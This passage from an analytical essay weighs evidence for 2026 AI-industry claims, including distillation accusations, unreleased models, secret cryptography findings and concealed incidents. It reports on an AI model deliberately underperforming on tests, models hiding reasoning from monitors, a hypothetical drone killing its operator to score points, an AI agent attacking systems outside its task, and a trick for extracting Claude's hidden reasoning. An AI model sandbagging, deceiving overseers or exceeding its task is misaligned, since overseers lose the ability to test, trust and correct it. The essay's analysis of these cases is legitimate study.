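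The error suggests that the agencies were careless in matching the models a company had queried to the products it had trained, though it does not show that DeepSeek or Moonshot is innocent. Their claim that Moonshot trained K3 on Fable's outputs depends on the same kind of match. The dates make that claim possible, but the agencies may have known only that Moonshot had queried Fable shortly before K3 came out, and assumed that it used the outputs to train K3.

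The agencies deserve a B for their general record. The broad claim rises to 2 (probably true) rather than 1 because the agencies may have relied partly on Anthropic. The narrow claim stays at 3 because the only earlier report of it came from the same government.

### Anthropic's September report

Two days later Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes distillation campaigns by seven Chinese companies. The report alleges that Moonshot silently forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's replies as if they came from Kimi, the model family that includes K3. It says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

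According to Anthropic, Moonshot also saved at least some of these exchanges and extracted Claude's reasoning from them. Claude does not normally show customers its raw reasoning. Instead, it returns a reference that Anthropic's system can use to look up the reasoning later. Moonshot allegedly saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn the reference back into the full reasoning.

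Anthropic attributed over 23 million exchanges to Moonshot between May and July. If the ten days were typical, forwarded customer requests made up only about 12 per cent of these, so most of the traffic came from something else. Some of the traffic must have come too late to train K3, which launched about two weeks before the end of July.

Moonshot may have forwarded customers' requests to Claude because it was short of computing power and needed to keep its service going. That would have deceived its customers, some of whom had entered confidential data, but it would not be distillation. A shortage would not explain the extraction of Claude's reasoning, though, if Anthropic described that correctly.

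The most important detail for the narrow claim is in the introduction, where Anthropic wrote that none of its misuse cases involved Fable or the Mythos models "with the exception of one illicit distillation case". Fable appears as a target only in the case of Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, whose researchers tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills and gave up. Moonshot sent the "vast majority" of its forwarded requests to Opus, another family of Claude models. Anthropic did not mention K3. It wrote that Alibaba had used Claude's answers for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but said only that Moonshot had used them for "its models".

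Anthropic, which owns the records, did not repeat the government's claim about Fable, and its own account seems to conflict with that claim. Both could still be true. Anthropic reported that SenseTime had bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. Moonshot could have bought Fable's answers in the same way, and Anthropic would not have seen them as Moonshot's traffic. Anthropic also described only selected cases, and it may not have wanted to publicize that a competitor had copied its best public model. The government may also have relied on an informant or intercepted messages. But officials may instead have seen heavy traffic from Moonshot to Claude and wrongly assumed that it went to the newest model.

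Beijing rejected the agencies' accusations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. It had also rejected the White House's accusations in April, and would probably have done so even if they were true.

### One source or two?

Anthropic wrote in February that it was sharing technical indicators with the authorities, so some of the government's information probably came from the company. Counting Anthropic and the government as fully independent sources may repeat the mistake analysts made about the sources on Iraq's mobile factories.

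However, the agencies cannot have relied on Anthropic alone, because they listed models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, whose customer records Anthropic does not hold. The agencies' list of accused companies also differs from Anthropic's. Both lists include DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and Zhipu, but only the agencies named StepFun, and only Anthropic named Xiaomi and SenseTime.

Apart from Fable, the newest Claude model in the agencies' entry on Moonshot is Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and the only Opus model is Opus 4.1, from August 2025. Anthropic had released several newer Opus models by the time of the traffic it described in its September report. The agencies therefore seem to have used older records for most of the entry and to have added Fable from another source, possibly the information Kratsios had used in July.

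The broad claim has two sources, which partly overlap. The US government is the only public source for the narrow claim, which it has made twice.

Both accusers had something to gain. Anthropic argued in its February post that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it already supported. It was also losing customers to the companies it accused. KrASIA's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions* reported that Kimi and Zhipu's GLM cost about one-twentieth as much per token as Anthropic's latest models, and that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase had moved much of its AI use to such models. But if Anthropic were inventing a story, it would probably have chosen a less embarrassing one, since this one required it to admit that thousands of fraudulent accounts had got past its checks and that Moonshot had defeated one of its protections.

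The Trump administration wanted to explain the rapid progress of Chinese AI without conceding that its restrictions were failing. Moonshot could face sanctions and lose its reputation for original research if it admitted that the accusation was true. It would also have to explain to Chinese customers, including an engineer at a major state-owned company, why it had sent their data to an American company. These motives are reasons to look for better evidence, but they hardly favour one explanation over another, because each side would have had them whatever Moonshot had done.

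Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who alleged it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries for training. The settlement may affect how much sympathy Anthropic deserves, but it has no bearing on whether Moonshot used Claude's answers to train Kimi K3.

### How distillation became theft

Some news outlets made it sound as if Moonshot had been accused of stealing the model itself. The News International's *US accuses China's Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic Fable* (2026) began by saying that the US had accused Moonshot of "stealing and secretly copying" Fable. Someone who read only that sentence could reasonably think that Moonshot had the model's weights, but Kratsios had accused the company of training on Fable's answers.

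Defense One's headline, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), also attributed the activity to China, but the agencies had accused six companies and judged only that the Chinese government was likely aware of it. In their summary, the agencies wrote about "extraction" and breaches of terms of use, not theft.

Journalists did not invent this language. Kratsios wrote of "stealing proprietary U.S. technology", and Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called the alleged distillation a "heist". American AI companies had also been urging policymakers to treat such copying as theft of intellectual property, according to CyberScoop. People can reasonably argue for that view, but a researcher who used these headlines to estimate how often companies have their weights stolen would count at least one theft of weights that nobody had alleged.

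### Weighing the explanations

Four explanations cover most of the possibilities:

- Fable was central: K3 would have been clearly weaker without its answers.
- Fable was minor: Moonshot used some of its answers, but they made little difference.
- Other Claude models only: Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers, but not on Fable's.
- No Claude outputs: Moonshot did not train K3 on Claude's answers, whatever else it did with them.

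The narrow claim is true under the first two explanations, but Kratsios's wording fits the first much better. The table gives illustrative probabilities for each explanation, and for each piece of evidence assuming that explanation is true. The starting probabilities reflect Anthropic's February report and the short time Fable had been available.

| | Fable central | Fable minor | Other Claude models only | No Claude outputs |
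|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in mid-July | 5% | 20% | 45% | 30% |
| Chance that Kratsios would make his claim | 50% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Probability after 22 July | 11% | 36% | 40% | 13% |
| Chance that the agencies would repeat it | 90% | 90% | 60% | 40% |
| Probability after 8 September | 14% | 45% | 34% | 7% |
| Chance that Anthropic would report heavy traffic from Moonshot | 80% | 80% | 80% | 20% |
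| Chance that Anthropic would link Fable only to Zhipu | 10% | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| Probability after 10 September | 3% | 38% | 56% | 3% |

The figures for the agencies are close together because the agencies were unlikely to contradict a White House adviser in public, even if their own evidence was thin. The heavy traffic Anthropic reported is strong evidence against the last explanation but does not help distinguish between the other three.

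The table omits several other facts because they fit every explanation about equally well. One is K3's strong performance, which could also be due to technical innovations by Moonshot's researchers. Another is that Kimi sometimes identified itself as Claude. AI Productivity, a small website, suggested that this might come from training on Claude's answers or from forwarding requests to Claude. Anthropic's September report makes forwarding more plausible, so the behaviour is weak evidence of distillation unless someone reproduces it with K3's published weights.

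On these figures, the chance that Moonshot used Fable at all rose from 25 per cent in mid-July to 59 per cent after the advisory, then fell to 41 per cent after Anthropic's report. The Admiralty grade for the narrow claim stayed at 3 throughout because the scale is too coarse to show such changes. The chance that Moonshot trained K3 on answers from some Claude model is 97 per cent on the same figures. That is too high for a conclusion that depends so much on Anthropic's reading of its own logs, and about 90 per cent seems more reasonable.

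The estimate for Fable deserves low confidence. If the advisory were as strong and independent a piece of evidence as Kratsios's statement, the final figure would rise from 41 to 48 per cent. If Anthropic's introduction were loosely worded, and its failure to link Moonshot to Fable were not evidence either way, the figure would instead rise to 62 per cent. The estimate therefore depends more on how one sentence by Anthropic is read than on how much weight the three government agencies' advisory is given.

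Anthropic could improve the estimate by letting an auditor count the Fable requests that came from Moonshot's accounts between 9 June and 15 July. The narrow claim would probably be true if there were hundreds of thousands, but would depend on purchased transcripts or secret intelligence if there were almost none. Even then, only Moonshot's training records could establish how much Fable's answers improved K3.

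Outsiders may also be able to test the claim. The agencies advised developers to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation. If Anthropic gave suspicious accounts distinctive wrong answers in June or early July, anyone could check whether K3 repeats them, much as the MiniCPM team did with its bamboo strips.

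## Reports of capabilities that developers have not shown

Anyone who doubted the accusation against Moonshot could at least download K3. When a developer hasn't released a model, outsiders have little evidence except what insiders tell them, and an insider may know one part of the story well and have heard the rest from colleagues.

### Q* and the letter to OpenAI's board

OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, and the company announced his return four days later. According to Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023), several researchers had written to the board before the dismissal about a discovery that they said could threaten humanity. Two anonymous people told Reuters that the letter and the discovery, an algorithm called Q* (pronounced "Q star"), were key developments before the board acted.

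Reuters had not seen the letter, and a source told The Verge that the board never received one, as The Decoder reported. Versions of the Reuters story also differed. In the version by Tong, Dastin and Hu (2023), researchers "sent" the board a letter, while in another they "wrote" one. Only "wrote" is compatible with The Verge's account, because people can write a letter without sending it.

OpenAI acknowledged the Q* project in an internal email after Reuters contacted it, according to Fortune (2023). A week later, Altman declined to discuss what he called an "unfortunate leak".

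Q* could reportedly solve grade-school maths problems. OpenAI's GPT-4 had already scored 92 per cent on a standard set of such problems, so the advance was presumably in the method. Reuters reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had renamed the project Strawberry and was using it to improve reasoning. That September OpenAI released o1, a model trained by trial and error to work through a problem at length before answering. On a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, o1 scored 83 per cent and the older GPT-4o 13 per cent. Other developers soon adopted the approach. OpenAI does not appear to have published how much of o1 came from Q*, so the evidence for the connection comes from press reports.

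Later accounts of the dismissal do not support the story about the letter. A law firm hired by OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the board had lost trust in Altman, and that concerns about safety or the pace of development were not the cause. Helen Toner, who had voted to remove him, said the board could not rely on what he told it. In a 2025 deposition, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, described a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct he had sent to directors. These sources were on opposing sides, and none of them cited a letter about Q* as the reason.

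| Part of the story | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI had a project called Q* | Confirmed by the company |
| The project was an important advance in reasoning | Largely borne out, if o1 came from it |
| Researchers wrote a letter of warning | Uncorroborated |
| The letter helped cause Altman's dismissal | Contradicted by later accounts |
| The discovery could threaten humanity | Not borne out by Q* or o1, and still disputed for their successors |

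In November 2023 the story as a whole deserved an F3, but a single grade doesn't show how much its parts differed in accuracy. The sources were right about the research, ten months before the public could see the result, and apparently wrong about the board. That would make sense if they worked near the project and heard about the board second-hand.

### What two dozen sources can establish

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Mills cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these were difficult, "if not impossible", to contain or control in internal tests.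 Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

This is strong evidence about what some staff believe, because people are the best sources on their own opinions. Several had already said similar things under their own names. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote that people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, replied that Coxon was correct, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Fortune (2026) quoted another insider as saying that more senior employees were more concerned.

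The number of sources does not show how common the belief is. The two companies employ thousands of people, and those who talk to a reporter about danger are probably more worried than those who don't. A staff survey with a high response rate would be much better evidence than another dozen interviews.

Two dozen sources are much weaker evidence about what the models can do. Someone can be familiar with a debate without having run a test or read its results, and readers cannot tell how many of the sources had first-hand knowledge, as with the 17 anonymous sources in the Supermicro story. Colleagues also read the same internal reports, so many of the sources may be repeating a single report.

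Some of the claims about capability have other support. Anthropic itself disclosed in August that it had a "Model 2" that was noticeably better at many internal tasks, and that it did not plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Mills pointed out that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. So the companies have stronger models than the public can use.

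But a company may keep a model internal for ordinary reasons. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never intends to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. The improvement was also smaller than that from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year. "Far more powerful" may describe models newer than Model 2, but the public evidence doesn't show how large the gap is.

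A judgement that a model is unsafe to release can also change quickly. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August because it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that it would soon release Astra broadly and limit the strongest hacking functions to trusted testers. The employees Mills interviewed may be describing models that will be released with similar restrictions, or a harder problem that restrictions will not solve.

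OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage. It also said it had delayed the first stage of training a recent model to improve security. Neither company denied that its staff were worried or that it had stronger models. Both avoided saying whether they could control those models, so that part of the report remains uncorroborated.

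The claims became stronger as people repeated them. Axios' headline called the models "too powerful to ever release", although some of its own sources thought the problem could be fixed. Mills's sources feared that executives would choose profits over safety. The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026) turned this fear into an accusation that managers were already putting the race ahead of safety. Anyone using the claim should therefore quote the original.

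### The cryptography findings of December 2026

A week later the US government announced, without giving details, that AI companies had found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects internet traffic. In a joint statement on 2 December, ONCD, NSA, and CISA (the White House cyber office and two security agencies) wrote that the discoveries affected "some cryptography currently in use" but posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told operators of classified systems to move at once to post-quantum cryptography, which uses mathematics that should resist today's computers and future quantum ones.

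On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They have a good reason to withhold these details, since a published attack would help criminals and foreign governments, but almost nobody can check the claim without them.

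Much of the public discussion was guesswork about which systems were affected. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) separated official statements from hearsay and inference. He also warned against confusing the secret findings with papers Anthropic had published on 30 November about the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. Outside cryptographers had judged those papers interesting but no threat to systems in use.

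| Claim | Who made it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies found weaknesses in cryptography now in use | The US government, Anthropic and OpenAI | The companies' findings |
| Assume that RSA and elliptic curves are affected | Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare | A private briefing |
| 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than believed | Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer | Inference from the NSA's advice |
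| The elliptic curve P-256 was broken | Bruce Schneier, a security expert | One unnamed source |

RSA and elliptic curves are the two main systems that websites use to establish secure connections, and P-256 is one widely used curve. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) drew his conclusion by comparing the new advice with the agency's standing recommendations. That is a sensible approach, but Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA told operators to remove methods it had not approved for government use, so part of the list may restate older policy. Schneier published his source's claim a day after Valsorda's analysis, so the claim and the analysis may not be independent unless the source had seen the findings.

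The word "broken" added to the confusion, because cryptographers call a system broken if an attack needs fewer steps than its designers promised. P-256 should take about 2¹²⁸ steps to defeat. An attack that took 2¹⁰⁰ would be about 270 million times faster, but a machine performing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years. Schneier's source could therefore have been right, and so could the experts in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), who said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

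The companies very likely found something real (perhaps 95 per cent). They could be mistaken, but the NSA employs many mathematicians who could have checked the discovery, and British officials also confirmed an undisclosed discovery, according to Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. The companies have also accepted the expense of moving up the replacement of their own cryptography, from several years away to the first half of 2027. The agreement between official and corporate statements is weaker evidence than it seems, because the companies consulted the government closely on what to disclose. The severity of the weaknesses cannot yet be checked.

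### Did the NSA ask for a pause?

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The newspaper cited people familiar with the matter, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). Three days later, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) said that the administration had asked the companies to pause, and that it was unclear whether all of them had done so.

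*Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) recounts a 30 November report in The Information that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had already told the company's researchers to stop using its AI on problems that might break cryptography. That is consistent with an NSA request, but Chen could have had the same worry without one.

The companies' joint statement did not announce a pause or mention a request for one, but it cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies would have had little reason to include this argument if nobody had suggested slowing down, although the news reports alone could have prompted it.

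*NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) described the agency as pushing back on the reports on 8 December. The agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause, according to *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026). An agency could ask two companies to stop one line of research and still truthfully say that it isn't slowing AI.

The NSA has been more direct in the past, and will sometimes deny a specific claim. In April 2014 Bloomberg, citing two anonymous sources, reported that the agency had known for at least two years about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, and had exploited it. The NSA denied this outright within hours. Nobody outside the agency has been able to establish who was right.

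Suppose the chance that the request was real was 20 per cent before the Times published, and that its report was ten times as likely if the request was real as if it was not. The report then raises the probability to 71 per cent. VandeHei may have spoken to some of the same people, so his report is perhaps only twice as likely if the request was real, which raises the probability to 83 per cent. If the NSA was 1.5 times as likely to avoid the question after making a request as after making none, the probability rises to 88 per cent. These inputs are guesses, but reasonable alternatives still leave the request likely. It is much less clear whether either company complied.

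### Claims that carry their own proof

In 2026 cryptographers also saw claims they could check without trusting the people who made them. RSA encryption is secure only if nobody can work out which two prime numbers were multiplied to make a much larger number. Multiplying 83 by 97 to get 8,051 is quick, but finding 83 and 97 from 8,051 takes longer, and the difference becomes enormous for numbers with hundreds of digits. On 3 September Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit challenge number with the help of a coding agent, and on 19 September Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit one using Claude. Anyone with a computer could confirm either result by multiplying the two primes.

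The challenge works because the company RSA chose the numbers and published them decades ago. Neither Lu nor Weis could have multiplied two primes of their own and pretended to have found the factors.

Computer-checked theorems work in a similar way. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s. Both companies supplied versions for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. A reader doesn't need to trust the company, the model or the argument, but still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the original problem.

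A valid proof can also reveal a hidden capability. In September OpenAI announced that an unreleased model more powerful than Astra had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Mathematicians could check the proof without access to the model. Since human experts had failed to solve the problem for decades, a correct proof would be strong evidence that OpenAI had a model with unusual mathematical ability.

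But such evidence confirms only the result. The factors of an RSA number don't show how much computing time the work took or how much of it a human did. A correct proof doesn't show how many attempts failed first, whether an employee supplied the main idea, or whether the model can do anything similar in biology. The public still depends on the company's account for that information.

### Could the secret findings be checked?

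A cryptographic commitment would let the companies show later that they had the findings now. A company runs its secret document, together with a long random number, through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. It publishes the string immediately, then releases the document and number later. Anyone can then repeat the calculation to check that the document is the same, since even a small change would produce a different string. Galileo did something similar in 1610, when he announced a discovery about Saturn as an anagram and revealed the solution months later. Security researchers now often publish hashes of flaws they are waiting to disclose.

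A commitment proves only that someone had a particular document by a particular date, not that the document is correct. Someone could also commit to several contradictory predictions and later reveal only the one that came true, so observers should count the commitments as well as check them.

A zero-knowledge proof can go further by showing that a statement is true without revealing why. In a simple version, the checker asks random questions that someone without the secret could answer only by luck. If a cheat has an even chance of passing each round, the chance of passing 20 rounds is about one in a million. Google researchers designed a more efficient attack on 256-bit elliptic curves for a future quantum computer. In March 2026, they published a zero-knowledge proof that the attack worked as described, while keeping its design secret.

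Anthropic and OpenAI could try the same approach, but they would first have to state exactly how many steps their attack needs and write the attack in a form that a proof system can handle. Many zero-knowledge systems rely on elliptic curves, so the companies would also have to choose one that doesn't.

If the attack were already practical, outsiders could use a simpler test. They could generate a public key by an open random process, so that nobody knew the matching private key, and ask the companies to find it. Anyone could check the answer in a fraction of a second. But VandeHei reported that the companies had not cracked encryption and only believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The companies could demonstrate the attack on a smaller key, but outsiders might then wonder whether they had found a new method or just used more computers.

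Similar proofs are becoming possible for AI models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system in which a provider commits to a model and then proves that a given answer came from it. An auditor could use this to confirm that a company had tested the model it claimed to have tested. The proof could not show that the company had no stronger model, or that the tested model had performed as well as it could.

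The most practical option for the cryptography findings is a panel of trusted reviewers. The NSA did this in 1993, when it let five outside experts study Skipjack, a secret cipher for telephones. They reported no significant risk that anyone could break it by a shortcut. After the government declassified the cipher in 1998, other cryptographers soon found an attack on 31 of its 32 rounds of scrambling, but none on the full version, so the panel's conclusion held up. The panel's report did not cover the system that gave the authorities access to users' keys, and in 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in that system.

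Some outsiders, including Prince, have already seen information about the new findings. But Soghoian understands that the people who know are sworn to secrecy, and they risk losing access if they speak. He also notes that many cryptographers distrust the NSA, which has secretly weakened standards before. A panel chosen partly by academic cryptographers could read the findings and publish a signed statement of which systems are affected and roughly how many steps an attack takes. This would give attackers some information, but it would probably do less harm than the current mixture of official hints and rumours does to defenders.

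### When a model hides what it can do

In the cases so far, the developer knew more than it revealed. A developer can also underestimate its own model if the model recognises a test and performs below its ability.

Apollo Research, a British group that tests AI models, showed in December 2024 that a model can deliberately underperform on a test. It gave models an arithmetic test and let them find a document saying that a high score would lead the developer to remove their arithmetic skills. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99 to 34 per cent. Because the researchers had given the model a clear motive, the experiment does not show how often this happens in ordinary tests.

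Evidence that models notice tests has become much stronger since then. The International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of independent experts and published in February 2026, found that models were increasingly able to tell tests from real use. In September, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam said that models were getting better at telling when someone was watching them, according to The New Voice of Ukraine. Mills's sources also said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for human monitors. However, noticing a test does not mean deliberately failing it, and the public evidence for deliberate failure outside purpose-built experiments is weaker.

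The distinction matters less to someone reading a test score, because poor testing can also produce a low score. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI argued that published tests may also fail to reflect how a company uses a model internally. He noted that companies had run models internally without the safeguards they use in public.

Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that a model has some dangerous skill. Models with the skill fail a test for it 30 per cent of the time, and models without it fail 98 per cent of the time. A failed test then lowers the probability from 40 to 17 per cent. If models with the skill can recognise the test and fail it 70 per cent of the time instead of 30, a failed test lowers the probability only to 32 per cent. A pass raises it to above 90 per cent in either case.

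Running more tests helps only if they can miss a capability for different reasons. If each test has a 30 per cent chance of missing the capability, and the causes are independent, three failed tests would reduce the probability that the model has it to about 2 per cent. But a model that recognises all three tests and hides its skill would fail them all, so the second and third would add almost no evidence.

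Testers can make it harder for a model to hide a skill by briefly training it on the task. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere trained some models to underperform and asked another team to identify them. Changing the prompts did not reliably reveal the hidden skills, but training on even one correct example did. Such training sometimes also improved models that had not been hiding anything, so an improvement after training does not prove that the earlier failure was deliberate.

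A test in which a model succeeds is much easier to interpret than one in which it fails. In September, OpenAI said that Astra had reached the company's "critical" level for hacking, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). On 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute published a test of GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. In every completed run, both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help. The network had no deliberately planted weakness. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The institute concluded that the result supported OpenAI's rating.

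During the test, the models' safeguards were switched off by the institute, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models more access than intended. These conditions limit how far the result applies to a real company with a security team, but they don't cast doubt on what the institute observed the models do. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded and probably lacked the skill.

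The institute could also test only the models that OpenAI let it use. Outside testers can confirm a capability that a company has announced, but they don't know to ask for a model the company hasn't mentioned.

### Hype and concealment

AI companies have reason to exaggerate their models' capabilities when raising money and to understate them when worried about regulation. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both reasons at once. Within two weeks, both warned that AI was advancing faster than regulation, released their most powerful models yet and filed confidentially for a stock market listing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*. Sceptics could take the warnings as advertising, because suggesting that a model might be too dangerous to sell also implies that it is impressive.

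Coxon wrote that the fear was "not a marketing stunt" and that executives tended to sound calmer in public than in private. His denial alone is weak evidence, since anyone taking part in a marketing stunt would deny it too. But he probably gave something up by resigning from a company that was about to go public. The employees who spoke to Mills also had little to gain financially from a story that their companies might not be able to sell their best products.

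The same test works for companies. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview model to a selected group of companies in April. Anthropic gave up short-term sales by doing this, which makes its warning more credible than one attached to a product already on general sale. The limited release is not conclusive evidence, because exclusivity can attract large customers and a company may lack the computing power to serve everyone.

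Concealment is harder to detect because there is no announcement to examine. VandeHei reported that the NSA scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. A company that expects such treatment has a reason to understate what a new model can do. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI say they promptly reported the cryptographic weaknesses to the government, though the public heard nothing for months. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from a company's public silence whether the regulator knows.

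Anthropic's stock market listing gives outsiders a new source of evidence in the company's filings. Investors can sue over false statements in them, so a specific claim there about what its models can or cannot do carries more legal risk than an employee's hint on X. Vague warnings about future risks carry little legal risk, and companies routinely include dozens of them.

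## Reports of concealed incidents at AI companies

Investors can sue an AI company over false statements, but until recently hardly any laws required AI companies to report accidents to anyone. The public usually heard about accidents from former employees, reporters or victims, whose accounts varied widely in accuracy.

### The GPT-4 test in India

In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had recently left OpenAI, told the New York Times about Microsoft's 2022 test of a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Some OpenAI employees believed that this version contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. The two companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve such models before the public used them. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft ran the test without the board's approval.

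Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, replied that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Soon after the article appeared, he took that back. Microsoft had investigated further and found that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the safety board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

Kokotajlo's account was second-hand, so a careful reader would have given it no better than a 3 (possibly true). He had been willing to lose OpenAI shares worth most of his wealth rather than sign an agreement not to criticise the company. That is good evidence that he was sincere, but he could still have been repeating a mistaken story. Shaw's denial looked stronger because it was specific and Microsoft could check its own records. However, he was speaking for a company with more than 200,000 employees and evidently had not yet heard from those who knew what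 had happened.

OpenAI's independent directors had not known about the test either. *The Optimist*, a 2025 biography of Sam Altman by the journalist Keach Hagey, reports that they learned of it when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway as they left a six-hour board meeting where nobody had mentioned it. Information about the test spread so poorly inside the two companies that Shaw's first answer may well have been an honest mistake. Microsoft's admission confirms the claim, because the company had no reason to admit to something embarrassing that it had not done.

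### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

OpenAI kept a 2023 intrusion into its internal messaging system from the public for over a year. *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times report republished by The Star, cited two people familiar with the incident. The intruder copied details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* added that the intruder was not thought to have obtained training data, algorithms or customer data.

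CryptoSlate's *OpenAI did not reveal security breach in 2023* reports that OpenAI executives told the staff and the board about the breach in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI. The executives gave as reasons that the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners, and that they believed the intruder was a private individual with no links to a foreign government.

The first reason reflects American law, which generally requires companies to notify people whose personal data an intruder has taken but imposes no such duty for research secrets. The second depends on OpenAI having identified the intruder correctly. OpenAI had not told the FBI, which was better placed to judge that.

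Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, had alluded to the breach on a podcast a month before the Times published its story. He had earlier warned the company's board that its security was too weak to keep out Chinese spies. OpenAI's spokeswoman disputed his description of the company's security, but said that OpenAI had dealt with the incident and told the board before he joined. Her statement confirmed the incident but not what the intruder had taken, which only the two anonymous sources have described.

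Hundreds of employees had known about the breach for about 15 months before the Times reported it. This weakens the argument that a rumour must be false because "someone would have talked".

### The drone that attacked its operator

Kokotajlo was right about a test he had only heard about, but Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who was much better placed as the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, misled the press in May 2023. He told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites. A human operator had the final say and sometimes refused permission to attack, so the drone killed the operator, he said. When its trainers taught it not to do that, it destroyed the communications tower the operator was using.

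The Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the conference, put a summary on its website, and news outlets around the world picked it up. An Air Force spokeswoman denied that the service had run any such simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken, and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military that the Air Force had never tried.

Hamilton's rank and job justified rating him at least a B as a source. His story was also plausible, because researchers had documented many simulated agents that found unintended ways to score points. But a story made up to illustrate that behaviour would have been just as plausible, and this one apparently was. The society's summary gave no date, programme name or second witness. Most of the articles relied on that summary, so they counted as one source. A reporter could have settled the matter by calling Hamilton and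 asking whether he had seen the results himself.

The simulation very probably never took place. A real one would have involved programmers and left records, and no record or witness appears to have surfaced in the three and a half years since. The retraction alone doesn't prove this, because an officer under pressure from his superiors might also withdraw a true story.

### Five days without a culprit

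In July 2026, AI agents trying to pass a test attacked a target outside their instructions. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had carried out an entire intrusion into part of the model-sharing site's network. The system had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, the passwords and digital keys that give access to other systems. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion, logged more than 17,000 actions, closed the security gaps and informed the police. It was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data.

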